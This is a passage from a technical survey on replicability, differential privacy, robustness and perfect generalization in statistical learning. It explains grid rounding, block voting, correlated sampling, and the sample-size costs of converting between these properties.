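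Uniform stability does not give the same protection because, as *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) points out, further calculation on the output can destroy it. A classifier can have a stable loss and still encode its training sample in the low-order digits of its parameters. An analyst who reads those digits can build another classifier that does well on the sample and badly elsewhere. Robustness does not give this protection either, since writing one person's record into the digits of a median after the fifth decimal place adds almost nothing to its error.

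### The same answer from two samples

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, defined replicability, under the name reproducibility, as a property of an algorithm. Let S and S′ be independent samples from the same population and r the algorithm's random bits. The algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every population,

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

If a research team publishes its method and its random bits, another team can collect new data and, most of the time, get exactly the same result. Replicability also implies generalization, because an output that would almost certainly have been the same on another sample is nearly independent of the sample used. Replicability is easier to check than privacy, since a tester can run the algorithm on fresh samples and count how often the outputs differ.

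The basic method is to round an average to a randomly placed grid. In the running example, the means of two samples of 100,000 draws differ by about 0.0036 on average. If the grid's cells are 0.036 wide and both teams use the same random offset, a boundary falls between the two means about one time in ten. Otherwise both teams publish the midpoint of the same cell, which is within about 0.02 of the sample mean. Reducing disagreement to 1 per cent takes cells ten times as wide, or a hundred times as many records at the same width. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of records must grow as 1/ρ², where ρ is the probability of disagreement.

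If the grid is fixed, μ may lie exactly on a boundary, and the two means then fall in the same cell only half the time. Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, report that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement more than half the time on any non-trivial statistical task. (Max Hopkins is not the Samuel Hopkins of the robust-to-private conversion.) Let η be the highest agreement probability that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee for a task. They prove that, with enough records, ρ-replicability needs at most log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) shared random bits, rounded up. For a single mean, η is one half, so eight bits are enough to keep disagreement to 1 per cent.

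*Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) notes that sharing even a few bits can be impractical if the first team did not record them. Without shared bits, one can require that the answer almost always come from a short list. *The Price of List Replicability* (2026) proves that estimating the biases of d coins to within α, with a list of d + 1 possible answers, takes at least about d²/(α² ln d) samples.

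### A vote among blocks

Suppose the data holder splits the 100,000 records into 200 blocks of 500 and runs a replicable algorithm on each block with the same random bits. Most blocks then give the same output, and the holder uses a differentially private method to publish the most common one. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Stability is Stable* that this turns any replicable algorithm into an (ε, δ)-private one. The private algorithm needs about ln(1/δ)/ε times as many records, with an extra factor for the failure probability. The idea comes from earlier work on privacy for people who each contribute many records, where each person's data form a block.

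Changing one record affects only one block, so it can change only one vote. The holder can therefore use propose-test-release with a proposed sensitivity of zero. The test counts how many votes would have to change before another output could win. If all 200 blocks agree, about 100 votes would have to change. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001 the threshold is 28, so the vote passes. At ε = 0.1 and the same δ the threshold is 138, and the holder needs more than 276 blocks.

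This also makes the result robust, whatever algorithm runs inside the blocks. An adversary who replaces 60 records changes at most 60 votes, so the original winner still leads by at least 140 to 60, and the test refuses to answer in at most about one in a thousand runs. By comparison, group privacy at ε = 0.5 guarantees a failure rate below 1 per cent only when the adversary replaces at most 17 records.

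The robustness ends at about 72 corrupted records, where refusals become common. An adversary with 1 per cent of the data controls 1,000 records, enough to put five in every block. To withstand this, the algorithm run on each block must also be robust. The median of a 500-record block, for example, moves by only about 0.025 when five records are bad.

The vote also reduces accuracy. The mean of 500 draws has a standard error of 0.045, so the grid must be coarse enough for most blocks to fall in the same cell. With cells 0.5 wide, the holder refuses to answer about 6 per cent of the time, and the published value can be 0.25 from μ. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism is far more accurate on these data, even at ε = 0.1.

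### One huge record

Without the vote, the rounded mean is not robust, because replacing one of the 100,000 draws with the value one billion moves the mean by about 10,000 and changes the published cell. The rounded mean is still replicable on clean normal data, because neither team's sample contains such an extreme value.

The formal definition is stricter because it requires agreement for every population. Consider a population that is normal except that one record in 100,000 equals a billion. About 37 per cent of samples contain no such record. The two teams' means are close only if both samples contain the same number of these records, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. The rounded mean therefore fails the definition, unless the records have a known range and the cells are wide enough for that range.

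Replicability over every population thus protects against a few stray records, but not against many. Bun and colleagues show that when the two samples come from populations at total variation distance t, the agreement is at least (1 − t)^(2n) times the agreement for a single population. This factor is about 0.135 at t = 1/n, and effectively zero at t = 1 per cent with n = 100,000 records. They ask whether tighter bounds hold for particular problems.

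### Correlated sampling

Converting in the other direction is harder, because a fresh sample changes every record. Group privacy alone guarantees close output distributions on two fresh samples only when ε is well below 1/n. But the effects of random replacements partly cancel, so the distributions are already close when ε is well below 1/√n.

Replicability requires both teams to get the same output, but draws from two nearly identical distributions can still differ. Correlated sampling solves this when the set of outputs is finite. The shared random bits define a long list of random pairs (y, u), where y is an output and u is a number between 0 and 1. Each team goes down the list and publishes the first y whose probability under its own distribution is at least u. The teams disagree only if the first pair that either accepts is one the other rejects. If the distributions are at total variation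 distance t, this happens with probability at most 2t/(1 + t).

For 100,000 records and ρ = 0.1, Bun and colleagues' theorem requires an ε of about 0.00007, ignoring constants. At that ε, an optimal private estimator of the mean adds an error of order 1/(εn), or 0.14, which is much larger than the random grid's error. To convert an algorithm with an ordinary ε, the holder can run it on a small random subsample, which strengthens its privacy. If the original algorithm needs n records, the replicable one needs about n².

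For some problems this quadratic increase in records is unavoidable. Estimating the share of yes answers to each of d yes-or-no questions to a constant accuracy takes about ln d records without privacy, √d with approximate privacy and d with replicability. For d = 10,000, that is about 9, 100 and 10,000 records, ignoring constants and other logarithms. But when some rule in a finite class fits the data perfectly, a replicable learner built directly, without conversion, needs about as many records for a given accuracy as an ordinary learner, up to factors that depend on the class.

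Correlated sampling can also take exponential time, and Bun and colleagues show that some private algorithms have no efficient replicable counterpart. Their example uses an encryption scheme in which anyone can turn a ciphertext into a fresh random encryption of the same bit. The data are many encryptions of one unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick a record at random and re-encrypt it. An efficient replicable algorithm would output one ciphertext nearly every time the bit is 0, and another nearly every time it is 1. An eavesdropper could then break the scheme by re-encrypting an intercepted ciphertext many times, running the algorithm on the results and seeing which of the two ciphertexts came out. If one-way functions do not exist, correlated sampling is always efficient, so this separation requires some cryptographic assumption.

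Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, give the first polynomial-time replicable learner of parities for every distribution of examples. Its sample size grows as d⁶ for strings of d bits, which is 10^18 when d is 1,000, so its value is theoretical. The failure probability β adds only about ln(1/β)/α examples at error α. Georgiev and Hopkins had used robustness to show that no efficient, purely private learner can match this dependence on β unless RP = NP. So if RP ≠ NP, no efficient general conversion from replicability to pure privacy can preserve this dependence. The vote among blocks avoids this limit because it gives only approximate privacy.

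### What exact agreement costs

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics*, prove that replicably estimating a d-dimensional mean to within α takes about d²/(α²ρ²) records, even for normal data. In d dimensions the grid becomes a tiling of space by cells of diameter about α. Any such cell has at least about d/α of surface area per unit of volume. Two sample means differ by about 1/√n in each direction, so they fall in different cells with probability about d/(α√n). Setting this probability equal to ρ gives the bound. With d = 1,000 and α = ρ = 0.1, the bound is ten billion records, compared with about 110,000 for the private estimator at ε = 1 discussed earlier. No known tiling has the smallest surface area and also lets a computer find a point's cell quickly.

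Converting between these properties can reduce the number of records needed to solve many problems together. Suppose each of k problems has a replicable algorithm that uses n records. Running all k algorithms, with each one's chance of disagreement reduced to keep the total small, takes about nk² records, and converting through privacy takes about n²k. *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about nk by converting to perfect generalization instead. For 100 problems at 1,000 records each, that is 100,000 records instead of ten million or 100 million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

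The reduction in sample size disappears if each new problem may depend on earlier answers, and nk² records are then provably necessary. Each algorithm must produce its output before the next problem is known, so the disagreements between runs are independent and accumulate. When all the problems are known in advance, shared randomness can make the disagreements coincide. The composition theorem for differential privacy gives the same guarantee whether the problems are fixed in advance or depend on earlier answers.

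Replicability is much easier to achieve for mean estimation if the outputs may differ slightly. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025) observe in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* that two estimates within α of the truth are within 2α of each other, so any accurate mean estimator already satisfies this weaker form of replicability.

### Common root or common form

Noivirt and colleagues call stability "a unifying principle" and count robustness among its uses. The description fits privacy, replicability and perfect generalization because, for tasks with finitely many outputs, an algorithm with one of these properties can be converted into one with any of the others, with at most a roughly quadratic increase in the number of records. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) describes a growing number of such equivalences with approximate privacy. Hopkins and Moran add that the agreement probability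 η governs how many random bits a private algorithm needs.

Robustness has the same form, but it is not part of these equivalences. For example, a threshold rule labels a number positive if it exceeds some cut-off. When the numbers can be any reals, no private or replicable algorithm for learning such a rule can do better than random guessing for every population. A robust learner, however, can simply choose the cut-off with the fewest errors on the sample. An adversary who replaces a fraction η of the records changes every cut-off's error rate on the sample by at most η, so the chosen rule's error rate exceeds that of the best rule by at most 2η, plus sampling error.

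The robust-to-private theorem does not contradict this, because it relies on a fixed smoothing radius. For thresholds, error is the share of the population between two cut-offs. The acceptable cut-offs can form an arbitrarily short interval, so no fixed radius works for every population. When the parameter is finite-dimensional and a suitable radius exists, as for a normal mean, robustness leads to privacy, which in turn leads to replicability.

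Thresholds become learnable again if two runs of the learner do not have to agree exactly. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye give a learner whose two runs, with probability at least 1 − ρ, label at most a share γ of the population differently. It needs about 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²) records for an excess error of α. They also prove that approximately replicable learners still need at least one shared random bit, except for the simplest classes of rules.
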